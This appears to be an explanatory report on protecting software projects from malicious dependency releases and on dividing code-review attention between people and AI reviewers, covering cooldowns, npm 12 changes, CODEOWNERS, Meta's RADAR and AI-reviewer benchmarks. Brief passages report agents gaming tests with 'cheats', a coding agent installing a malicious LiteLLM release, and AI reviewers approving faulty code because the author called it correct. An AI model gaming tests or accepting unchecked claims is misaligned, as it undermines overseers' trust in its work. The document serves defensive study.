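The malicious version of axios was on npm for less than three hours, but Dependabot proposed it to one project within five minutes. A project that waited a few days after each release before adopting it would never have received the malicious version. This set waiting period is called a cooldown.

### What happens during the wait

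Suppose attackers publish a malicious version of the ferry project's retry library at nine on Monday morning, and npm removes it at noon. Dependabot checks for updates every day at ten. Without a cooldown, it opens a pull request on Monday, and CI installs the bad version before anyone has looked at it. With a three-day cooldown, Dependabot skips the release on Monday because it is only an hour old, and by Tuesday's check the release is gone.

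If Dependabot had checked at two in the afternoon instead, the project would have avoided the bad release even without a cooldown. If projects' daily checks are spread evenly over the day, only one in eight happens while a three-hour release is available. But a bad release that stayed up for a full day would reach every project that checks daily and has no cooldown. A three-day cooldown would still keep it out if npm removed it within those three days.

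Waiting to adopt a release protects the ferry project's developers only if somebody else examines it in the meantime, such as a security company, an independent researcher or the registry's staff. The developers won't read the update more carefully themselves just because they waited.

npm now does some of this checking before anyone can install a release. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), an automatic scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm may publish the package, hold it for a person to review, or block it. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out that npm was already scanning every version after publication, and that it hasn't said how much malware the scan catches. The article expects the scan to stop crude attacks but miss code that waits before doing any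 harm.

### How long do malicious releases stay available?

The most useful measurement comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

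Santos-Grueiro doesn't give a figure for a three-day wait, but it can be worked out from the other figures. The longest known time online was 2.5 days, and only one release had no known removal time, so waiting three days would have kept out the same 40 releases as waiting seven.

The five releases that a one-day wait might have let through came from two packages, one of which was eslint-config-prettier. ReversingLabs put the exposure in the eslint-config-prettier attack at about two hours, so the accounts disagree about how long that package's compromised versions were available.

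These figures probably make cooldowns look somewhat better than they are. The 41 releases come from only 12 attacks, and researchers can include only attacks that somebody found. Most of the attacks also happened before npm began scanning releases ahead of publication. If the scan now stops the malware that is easiest to spot, the attacks that get through may take longer to discover.

Older evidence also supports waiting. William Woodruff, who made an influential case for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in eight of them, the attackers had less than a week before somebody stopped them.

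### The three-day default

On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's version updates. Projects can choose a different period or turn the cooldown off, and security updates still open immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases its choice of a three-day wait partly on a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026. It says that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases, but doesn't say how many of the 21 attacks a three-day wait would have stopped.

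GitHub also cites more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, but many of them presumably concern packages that were malicious from the start. Delaying updates doesn't protect a developer who installs one of those by mistake. Santos-Grueiro searched the same database for attacks on established packages and found 1,654 affected packages in about three and a half years. Even if all of those attacks had happened in a single year, they would amount to only about a quarter of the 6,500.

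Few projects had chosen a cooldown before the change. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects with an active Dependabot configuration from July 2025, when the cooldown setting became available, to the end of April 2026. Only 135 (9%) adopted it. At that time, a project that left the setting out had no wait.

The researchers counted each type of package in a project separately, since a project can set one wait for npm packages and another for CI components. Of the 244 cases with a general waiting period, 157 (64.3%) used seven days. The rest ranged from two to 42 days.

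Tanaka and colleagues could identify the motive for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and 75 of those were purely for security. In 43 of the 75, the developers were responding to a warning from a security linter, a program that checks files for risky settings. According to Nesbitt, one such linter, zizmor, warns by default if a Dependabot cooldown is missing or shorter than seven days. Seven days may therefore be popular more because of the linter's threshold than because of developers' own estimates of the risk. Six projects raised their settings for particular package types during the study, all from three or four days to seven.

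These results suggest defaults matter more than the exact length of the wait. Even among popular projects, about nine in ten didn't turn on this free protection in its first ten months, and many of those that did were following a tool's advice. None of the 135 adopters had abandoned cooldowns altogether by the end of the study, so the wait doesn't seem very burdensome. If three days would stop nearly as many attacks as seven, as Santos-Grueiro's figures imply, a three-day default for everyone should provide much more protection than a seven-day wait in 9% of projects.

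However, the data end before GitHub changed the default, so they can't show how many projects have since kept it, lengthened it or switched it off. Tanaka and colleagues also caution that their study doesn't establish that either three or seven days is best.

### Do fixes arrive too late?

A cooldown also delays good releases, including those that fix vulnerabilities. Dependabot's exemption for security updates only partly solves this, because Dependabot opens a security update only after someone publishes an advisory about the vulnerability. If the retry library's maintainers release a fix on Monday and publish the advisory on Friday, Dependabot treats the fix as an ordinary update until Friday. The ferry project would get the fix on Monday without a cooldown and on Thursday with one.

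Three days is short compared with how long many projects take to install fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured this delay for Java packages distributed through Maven.

| Evidence of Dependabot in the project | Median delay in adopting a security release |
|---|---|
| Version updates configured | 10.4 days |
| Security updates | 73.2 days |
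| None | 110.6 days |

The projects differed in other ways, and those that configure version updates are probably better maintained, so Dependabot may not explain all of the gap. Still, a developer who turned off version updates for fear of malicious releases and relied on security updates alone would probably get fixes much later than one who kept version updates with a three-day wait.

For some software, waiting even three days is a serious risk. In the comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), one reader argues that language models make it easy to work out from a fix how to exploit the vulnerability, so users need to update at once. Another replies that most reported vulnerabilities do not matter for their own systems because other safeguards already cover them. Both can be right, since a web framework on a public server is more exposed than a tool a developer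 runs on a laptop. Tanaka and colleagues found a few projects that had made this distinction by exempting security-critical packages, such as cryptographic libraries, from the wait.

### What if everyone waits?

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because other people install new releases first. If a release is malicious, those people are attacked, which alerts everyone else. On this view, the protection would disappear if everybody waited.

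According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replied that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware quickly and don't need a victim to alert them. He also thinks some developers will always want new releases immediately. The same exchange recurred after GitHub changed Dependabot's default, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates*.

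The attacks described earlier give each side some support. Docker's staff found the malicious copy of Checkmarx's scanner through a check of new uploads. But an overloaded computer at one company exposed the malicious version of LiteLLM, and Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor while using an affected version. If everyone waited, some discoveries would probably be slower, but they wouldn't all stop. How much this would matter depends on what share of attacks scanners find before there are any victims, and neither Paterson nor Woodruff gives a figure.

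Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, where the registry holds every new release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during that time, and its maintainers would get a notification that could alert them if somebody had stolen their account. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait at least two to ten days before they enter its testing version.

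A queue would protect people who had never heard of cooldowns, and nobody would be an unwitting tester. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better in principle, but thinks it is hard to take away instant publication now that developers expect it. A queue would also need a fast route for urgent fixes, and somebody would have to decide which releases qualify. npm's five-minute scan works on the same principle, but with a far shorter wait.

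### Attacks that outlast the wait

A cooldown does nothing against malicious code that stays hidden longer than the waiting period. The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, so waiting three or seven days would not have been enough. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer, or a compromised build system.

Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* warns that attackers may also adapt by making their malware wait before it acts. The delay would help them evade defenders who look for suspicious behavior, but would help less against those who inspect the code or notice an unusual release. Axios's new dependency, for example, was suspicious because it was less than a day old, regardless of what its code did. A cooldown still makes such an attack harder because the malicious release has to go undetected through several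 days of inspection.

### Installing packages without the bot

Dependabot's cooldown delays only the pull requests that Dependabot opens. As Nesbitt points out, a developer can still run an install command and get a version that is ten minutes old. So can a coding agent. The agent that installed the malicious version of LiteLLM had updated the project's lockfile itself, so a Dependabot cooldown would have made no difference.

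In the axios attack, bots had opened pull requests in only 29% of the repositories that GitGuardian could analyse. Even if every bot had waited three days, the malicious version could still have reached most of the others.

A waiting period in the package manager covers more cases, because it applies to the install command no matter who runs it. Many package managers now offer one, but the defaults differ. According to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, recent versions of pnpm and Yarn wait one day by default, while npm waits only if someone turns the setting on. Gooding (2026) explains in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that Cargo, Rust's package manager, will also require developers to opt in.

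Settings with similar names can also give different protection. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm waits one day by default, but installs a newer release anyway if no version that meets the project's requirements is old enough. If a developer sets the wait explicitly, even to one day, pnpm enforces it strictly. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a worse failure in the compromise of the build tool Nx, where an old version of pnpm ignored the waiting-period setting. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for unrecognised settings.

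npm reads its configuration file whether a person or a coding agent runs it, so a waiting period set there applies to both, but only on machines and in projects that have the setting. ActiveState, which sells software security products, makes too broad a claim in *Beyond dependency cooldowns* when it argues that the wait doesn't bind an agent that suggests an install command mid-session. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* advises developers to set a three-day wait for their whole user account, which also covers installs outside any particular project. An agent running in a fresh cloud environment would still need its own copy of the setting.

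Cooldowns can also conflict with other advice given to agents. YUL, the tool that stops agents from choosing stale versions, directs them to the latest release, which may be only minutes old. In a project with a cooldown, YUL would have to offer the newest release that has passed the waiting period.

A company can avoid relying on individual settings by putting a gate between its computers and the public registries. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a gate that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In its first twelve days it blocked 71 downloads, about six a day, and the ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of popular tools. These results give some idea of the inconvenience at one company, but twelve days without a known attack can't show how much protection the gate provides.

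### Blocking install scripts

Cooldowns rely on somebody finding the malware in time. Another recent change to npm limits what a malicious package can do even if nobody has found it. npm no longer automatically runs install scripts, which are small programs that a package can include to run during installation. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as preparing code for a particular operating system. But GitHub explains in its overview of recent security changes that attackers use them to steal credentials during installation, before any program uses the package.

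npm 12, released in July 2026, doesn't run dependencies' install scripts unless the project has allowed them. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it also refuses by default to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. pnpm had blocked install scripts by default since January 2025, as Robert notes in a blog post about the change.

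This control is especially useful for the pull requests that dependency bots open, because CI usually installs the new version before a reviewer sees it. With npm 12, a malicious install script in the ferry project's retry library wouldn't run at that point. But malicious code in the library's ordinary source files could still run when CI tests the retry code. Rojas (2026), in *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines*, reports that some attackers have already begun to move their code out of install scripts for this reason.

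Developers also have to decide which install scripts to allow. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block extends to packages that need to compile code during installation, so some legitimate packages won't work without approval. Developers can approve scripts with an npm command, which records the approved packages in the manifest. The default block works without anyone reading code, but exceptions appear in pull requests as changes to the manifest, which reviewers often skim.

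## How can human reviewers' attention be moved to where it is needed?

Suppose the colleague who reviews the ferry pull request has 20 minutes for it. She decides to check the CI file and the manifest properly. That means confirming that CI still runs every test, and looking up who publishes the new library and how long it has existed. If each check takes five minutes, her time might change like this:

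| File | Lines changed | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Test | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| CI configuration | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Manifest | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Lockfile | 300 | 1 | 1 |

The reviewer now spends nine minutes instead of 17 on the source code and its test, so she might miss a bug in the retry loop that she would otherwise have found. Spadini and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they showed reviewers the tests first.

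Most reviewers can't expect more time. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code in each change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within a day fell (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*).

### Approval by named owners

A project lists its code owners in a file called CODEOWNERS, and GitHub requests their review of any pull request that changes their files. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring an owner's approval for changes to CI and other infrastructure files, and turning off auto-merge for those changes.

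They haven't tested the rule, but their data suggest that it wouldn't take much time. Only 9% to 10% of the merged agent-written pull requests they studied changed any infrastructure. Of those that also changed application code, about half or more contained just one infrastructure file.

Few popular projects use the feature in this way. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found a CODEOWNERS file in under 7% of the 10,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of the 645 valid files, 410 had a rule covering every file in the project, and 244 had only that rule. The most common rule for the folder that holds CI files appeared in 48 of the valid files, and a rule for npm's manifest appeared in ten. A rule that covers everything doesn't direct anyone's attention to the CI file, although the researchers describe the feature as concentrated on critical files such as these.

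Naming an owner also doesn't ensure that the owner takes part. The researchers looked at the latest merged pull request that changed an owned file in each of 162 projects. An owner had reviewed, approved or merged about 40% of these pull requests. The true share may be higher, because many projects name teams as owners and GitHub doesn't show their members to the public. The researchers also didn't record which projects required an owner's approval.

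Lulla and colleagues then compared the year before adoption with the year after in 139 projects that named individual owners. Human review actions per pull request rose by only 2%, but different people did the reviewing.

| Who did the reviewing | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | 20% | 25% |
| Others who had written at least 5% of a file | 45% | 32% |
| Everyone else | 35% | 43% |

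This fits the idea of a fixed budget of reviewer attention. The named owners reviewed more, but the group that had written much of the code reviewed less, and most of its lost share went to people in neither group. Some of that shift could be ordinary turnover, since the study didn't include projects without the feature for comparison.

A compulsory approval can become a formality if the owner is too busy or no longer involved. About 79% of the individual owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. Some people mainly review, so this isn't necessarily a problem. But the researchers checked ten such owners and found that four had reviewed no pull requests between 2022 and 2024. If a project required one of those four to approve a CI change, either the change would wait or the owner would have to approve an edit to a file they might barely know.

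Even a careless approval has some security value, because an attacker who controls one developer's account still needs a second person to act. The project has to require a human approver, though, since a bot approved the malicious update at Dott. A careless approval also won't catch an honest mistake in the CI file.

### Changing the order of files

Reviewers comment more on the files they see first, so a project could put the files that need the most care at the top. Bagirov and colleagues tested a simple version of this on past reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, sorting files from most changed lines to fewest. They scored each order 1 if the first file had received a comment, 1/2 if the first commented file came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on.

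Alphabetical order scored 0.538 on average and sorting by size scored 0.560, a very small improvement. The difference was larger for Kotlin files (0.448 against 0.538) but tiny for Java files.

The comparison probably understates the benefit. Reviewers originally saw the files in alphabetical order, which made files near the top more likely to attract comments. Alphabetical order also did better than random order, although a file's name should have little to do with how many problems it contains. However, the study only measured where comments had already appeared. Nobody reviewed code in the new order, so the study can't show whether reviewers would find more defects.

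Sorting by size would also be a bad choice for the ferry pull request. It would put the lockfile first, then the test, the source file, the CI file and the manifest. A better order would start with the CI file and manifest and end with the machine-written files.

The experiments with planted bugs suggest that reordering files could help reviewers find mistakes in the files at the top, but not that it would make them read more carefully overall. It would also have less effect on the many reviewers who already choose their own order.

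### Giving reviewers a risk score

A risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause trouble, so that reviewers can spend longer on the changes that need it. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) began with an existing program that predicts which changes contain defects. On the Qt project, about half of the changes it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 83% of the defective ones. The researchers judged this not good enough for code review and built their own tool, Gherald, which shows reviewers the history behind a change.

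Gherald gives separate risk scores to a change's author, files and methods (named blocks of code). The author's score is based on their overall experience in the project, recent activity and familiarity with the files. Gherald scales each of these measures against the highest value from the previous six months, and the author's risk is 1 minus the average of the three. A newcomer who scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0 would have a risk of 0.9.

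For a file with C recent changes and B recent bugs, the basic formula is:

risk = log(C + 2) × (B + 1) / (C − B + 1)

Older changes and bugs count for less. A file with eight recent changes and three recent bugs scores six times as high as one with eight recent changes and no recent bugs.

In the experiment, 48 people each reviewed three small changes to a Java library. The 26 who could see Gherald's scores found 30% of the known defects on average, compared with 12% for the 22 who couldn't. Thirteen of the 26 with scores found at least one defect, compared with five of the 22 without. The group with scores was also better at ranking the changes by risk. It found more defects per hour too, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

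These results are promising but fragile. The researchers planned for 106 participants, but 90 finished, and 42 of those were excluded for reasons such as skipping tasks or taking an unusually short or long time. If seeing the scores affected who met those criteria, the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The researchers also used a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the share of defects found, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

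The experiment can't show whether risk scores lead people to neglect low-scoring changes. One of the three changes in each set had no known defects, and the researchers counted only known defects, so a participant could ignore that change without missing any defect that counted.

Scores based on past bugs are also poorly suited to detecting attacks. By the time Jia Tan released the XZ Utils backdoor, the account had more than two years of useful contributions, which Gherald's formula would treat as a sign of low risk. A CI file that has never caused a known bug could get a low risk score even if nobody has checked it properly.

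### Letting low-risk changes skip human review

Meta merges some code changes without human review. Its system, RADAR, uses a model to estimate how likely each change is to cause a production incident, such as a failure in a live service. For most types of change, RADAR skips human review only if the estimated likelihood is low enough, an AI reviewer finds no sign of risk, and the automated checks pass.

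By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest scores are considered. The limit is usually 20% for changes written by AI systems, or 50% for automated tasks with a good record. Meta excludes some sensitive code altogether. It also excludes automated tasks with "test" in their names, so that they can't change the test infrastructure without a person looking.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high.

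Much of this difference would exist even if human review had no effect, because RADAR selects safe changes. In the researchers' example, the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, which makes a change in that group 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it. The reported rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge itself.

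A fairer comparison would use the same changes with and without human review. The closest evidence is a footnote reporting that experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. But the experts already knew the outcome, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. Meta also relaxed one risk limit from 25% to 50% of changes and reports no loss of safety, but it gives no separate figures for the two periods.

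RADAR creates a new class of changes that nobody reads. Meta limits the danger by delaying some merges so that a person can still object, capping how many changes each automated task can merge in a day, and blocking tasks that have caused incidents. These limits are sensible, but blocking a task works only if somebody notices the incident it caused, and a weak test may never cause a visible one.

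Random audits would be a better check. RADAR reviews up to about 25,000 changes a day and has merged 62% of those it has reviewed. If Meta sent a random 1% of the merged changes to people for careful review, they would have about 155 to review on a peak day, which would take about 52 hours at 20 minutes each. Meta could use the results to estimate how many mistakes remain in the unread changes, including ones that never cause an incident.

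### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

A low-risk label isn't the only reason people may stop reading carefully. In their habituation study, Yu and colleagues propose three remedies, none of which they tested:

- Rotate reviewers, so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' work.
- Flag long runs of approvals by one person and have somebody else check them.
- Show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside data on defects found later.

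Rotation would probably help most where a few people do much of the reviewing. In the study, 52 of the 400 reviewers had each submitted at least 50 reviews. But if agents write most of a project's code, everyone will soon have reviewed a lot of it, and rotation can only delay this. Rotation can also take work away from the people who understand it best. That is a particular problem for build files, where Nejati and colleagues' interviewees said a few specialists did most of the reviewing.

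A long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. If 95% of an agent's pull requests deserve approval, a perfectly careful reviewer has a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row (0.95^20), so most alarms triggered by such runs might concern careful reviewers. A run of 50 would be stronger evidence, since a careful reviewer has only about an 8% chance of producing one, but by then a careless reviewer would have approved a lot of code. Auditing a random sample of approvals avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that frequent approval is a bad sign.

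The dashboard has a weakness similar to that of Meta's incident counts. A reviewer's count of later defects may stay low because the reviewer reads carefully, or because defects are rarely found in the files they approve.

### Sharing the work of checking dependencies

A project can't free up enough time to read the code in hundreds of dependencies just by shifting its own reviewers' attention. But many projects use the same packages and could share the work. If an update to the retry library takes 20 minutes to read, 1,000 projects would spend 333 hours reading it separately, while one trusted reader could do it for all of them.

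Mozilla's cargo-vet checks a Rust project's dependencies against a list of recorded audits, and developers can import lists from organisations they trust. This gives a project evidence that somebody has looked at the dependencies' code, which a lockfile doesn't provide.

Sharing audits also concentrates the risk, because if the auditor skims an update, every project that relies on the audit inherits the mistake. Shared audits therefore make most sense for widely used packages, where a careful reading benefits the most people. That is also where He, Vasilescu and Kästner suggested concentrating the work.

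### Who should bear the cost?

The person who submits a change can also take on some of the review work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people in 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn, about reviewing pull requests they believed AI had largely written. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten such pull requests.

Survey respondents rated how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if CI passed. The table shows how many answered "likely" or "very likely" for four of the eight types of change.

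| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The differences probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about human-written changes always came first and the one about AI emphasized explanation more. Still, most respondents were willing to accept AI-written tests without asking for more, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that projects left most of the agents' test changes unreviewed. Other respondents said they had begun checking such tests more closely, but a survey can't show whether they have.

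Respondents mostly decided which AI-written pull requests were worth reviewing by how well the submitter had prepared them. About two thirds wanted CI to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, AI-generated description (65%), followed by missing tests and very large changes that the submitter hadn't split up (51% each). Only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of who wrote the code.

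These criteria help reviewers avoid wasting time, but they don't necessarily direct attention to the riskiest files. A small, well-described pull request could meet all of them and still have a mistake in its CI file.

Most respondents who discussed the difference in effort thought the submitter should understand the change, test it and be able to explain it. One objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". One would expect reviewers to say this, and the survey didn't separately ask people who mainly submit AI-written code. But their view makes practical sense, because the submitter already knows what the change is for, while a reviewer has to work it out.

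When asked what rule they would change, 171 respondents gave usable answers. A third of them wanted submitters to provide evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database update. About 18% wanted limits on the number of AI-written submissions, and 15% wanted risky changes to go to the person responsible for the affected area.

Many projects have started to set their own rules on AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use. Another study it cites found that the most common countermeasure in such policies was closing pull requests aggressively. Respondents were more lenient towards newcomers who seemed to be submitting AI-written code with little commitment to the project. Only 13% would close an apparently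 unedited submission, while 56% would first ask the newcomer to show they understood it.

Disclosure alone saves a reviewer little time. The developer in the ferry project would help more by explaining why she chose the retry library and linking to a CI run showing that all the old tests still ran. Her colleague might then check the manifest and CI file in four minutes instead of ten. But an agent can write a convincing explanation as easily as it writes the code, so the colleague still has to open the link.

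## Can AI reviewers cover what people do not read?

An AI reviewer can go through the ferry pull request without using any of the colleague's 20 minutes, except the time she spends reading its comments. If it did a good job on the files people skip, she wouldn't have to choose between reading the retry loop and the CI file.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

On GitHub, a developer can ask Copilot for a review as she would ask a colleague, or a project can request one automatically for every pull request. Copilot gets the change and any review instructions stored in the project. According to GitHub, it usually returns comments in less than 30 seconds, labelled high, medium or low severity, and some include a fix the developer can accept in a couple of clicks.

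By default, these comments are only advice, and Copilot's review doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option to make it count. An administrator has to turn the option on, and a project can limit it to certain file paths.

Suppose the ferry project requires one approval, and Copilot misses a mistake in the CI file. If Copilot can only comment, a person still has to approve the change and might notice the mistake. If Copilot's approval counts, the change can merge without a person reading it.

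Copilot takes its review instructions from the pull request's branch, so a change to the instructions affects the review of that same change. This is another form of circular verification, though GitHub presents it as a convenient way to test new instructions. Qodo, which sells a competing product, advises reviewers in *GitHub Copilot code review* to watch for such changes. Anthropic's service avoids the problem by using the copy of REVIEW.md already in the project.

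### Files that Copilot skips

Copilot doesn't review every file. *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* lists dependency management files, logs, and files in places that usually hold generated or third-party code. Its examples include the npm and Yarn lockfiles and the configuration file for Jest, a JavaScript testing tool.

Copilot therefore also ignores the 300 lockfile lines that GitHub hides from the ferry project's human reviewer. This sensibly avoids useless comments, since a language model can't judge a checksum by reading it any better than a person can. But a project that relies on Copilot to check its lockfile gets no check at all. Other AI reviewers may have different rules, but even one that read the lockfile would probably miss an attack like the one on eslint-config-prettier, where the malicious code was inside the package.

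### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only afterwards. The AI reviewers could search the whole project but were not told there was a bug. A bug counted as found if it was among a reviewer's five top-ranked findings.

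| Model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The last column is more relevant here because its bugs had got past whatever review the project did. Opus 5 found almost two thirds of them, which is good evidence that an AI reviewer can catch mistakes in source code that people miss. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier.

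A month later, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results. The best systems found only about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects, probably mainly because the study tested older models. GPT-5-mini, which both teams tested, found at most 33.7% of the defects, almost exactly its score on the bugs that people had found after the merge.

Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial AI reviewer. AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by how helpful its comments seemed could easily overestimate how many defects it catches.

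The scores on public projects may also be too high because the bugs and their fixes have been online for years, and some may have been in the models' training data. On 800 tasks from two private industrial code collections, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that gap to the private bugs being harder to see from the code change alone. Memorised fixes could account for some of the rest.

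The test also counts only how many known bugs a reviewer finds, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Opus 5 produced about six findings per review, in more than 1,000 words. The colleague on the ferry project would need four or five of her 20 minutes just to read them.

### Do AI reviewers have the same gaps as people?

AI reviewers don't get tired, but they also do worse on large changes. In Yang and colleagues' data, each additional kind of file in a change, such as tests or build files, was associated with about 20% lower odds of finding the bug. The ferry pull request has roughly four kinds: source code, a test, CI configuration and dependency files. If each additional kind lowers the odds by the same proportion, the odds of finding a bug in it would be about half those for a change to source code alone (0.795³ ≈ 0.50).

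The cause seems to be different, though. People often miss a bug because they barely look at the file, whereas the AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in 8% of their steps and sometimes trusted the author's claims about the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had described it as correct in both a code comment and the pull request description.

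Bugs visible in the change itself had 2.6 times the odds of being found. This suggests that mistakes in CI files are harder to catch, since the mistake may be a missing step that only someone who knows the project would expect.

Neither benchmark measures this directly. Yang and colleagues discarded bugs that reviewers had raised on files other than source code and filtered out comments about tests. CR-Bench-v2 draws on reported faults in Python programs, most of them logic errors. High scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show that an AI reviewer can check a manifest, a CI file or a weak test. Vaid's experiments provide some encouraging evidence on tests. An AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but all the cheats were attempts to satisfy a test that was plainly wrong.

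### Does AI-only review lead to fewer merges?

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares what happened to agent-written pull requests after different kinds of review. It draws 3,109 pull requests with review comments from the AIDev dataset and focuses on the 2,456 that had comments but no formal decision, because AI-only reviews appeared only in that group.

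| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

When both had commented, projects merged between 61% and 68%.

The researchers then looked at the comments on the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects had closed. They counted a comment as useful ("signal") if it contained keywords about serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws, or about architecture, performance and maintainability, and they checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful by this measure.

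Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. They can't establish this from their data, because they didn't rate the comments on the 127 AI-only pull requests that were merged. Those comments may have been just as noisy. The keyword method may also be too strict. The most common reviewer in this group was GitHub's security-scanning bot, and on average only 28% of its comments counted as useful.

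The AI reviewer may not have caused the lower merge rate either, because people tend to comment on changes they want. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests, 60 of them useful, and merges 80% of the useful ones and 10% of the rest. Its developers comment on 40 of the useful ones and 10 of the others, while an AI reviewer comments on the remaining 50. The project will then merge 66% of the pull requests with human comments and 38% of those with only AI comments, even if nobody reads the AI reviewer's comments.

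A lower merge rate could be a good result if the AI reviewer found real faults that should block a merge. The researchers acknowledge that correlation doesn't imply causation, but still recommend human approval, partly because changes reviewed mainly by people merge more often.

### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* argues that compulsory human review should end for most changes. It claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, and that having people review what agents write is a dead end. Agents produce plausible code faster than anyone can study it, so reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The project then spends developers' time on review, 10% to 15% of their hours at large organisations, without getting real assurance.

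The paper proposes replacing human review with an independent agent that checks each change. People would step in when that agent is unsure, or when the change is high-risk, involves a new architecture, or affects regulated code.

Yang and colleagues' results support this argument better than the paper itself does, since the paper contains no new data. Of every 100 bugs in their test, people caught 50 before the merge. Opus 5 caught about 40 of those 50 and 32 of the other 50. A project using both would catch about 82. Dropping the human reviewers would lose about ten of those, and dropping the AI reviewer would lose about 32. With Opus 4.6, dropping the human reviewers would have lost about 20, so the share of bugs that only people catch has been shrinking fast.

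This calculation is limited because the researchers chose equal numbers of the two kinds of bug, and because the test leaves out bugs that nobody found. The calculation also assumes that people would still find the same bugs when using an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-generated reviews redirected expert reviewers' attention. The experts found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

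A bigger problem is that *The End of Code Review* lists dependency updates among the changes that need only an agent's approval. The malicious axios release looked like a routine update, and an agent that approved it based on the version number and passing tests would have done no better than auto-merge.

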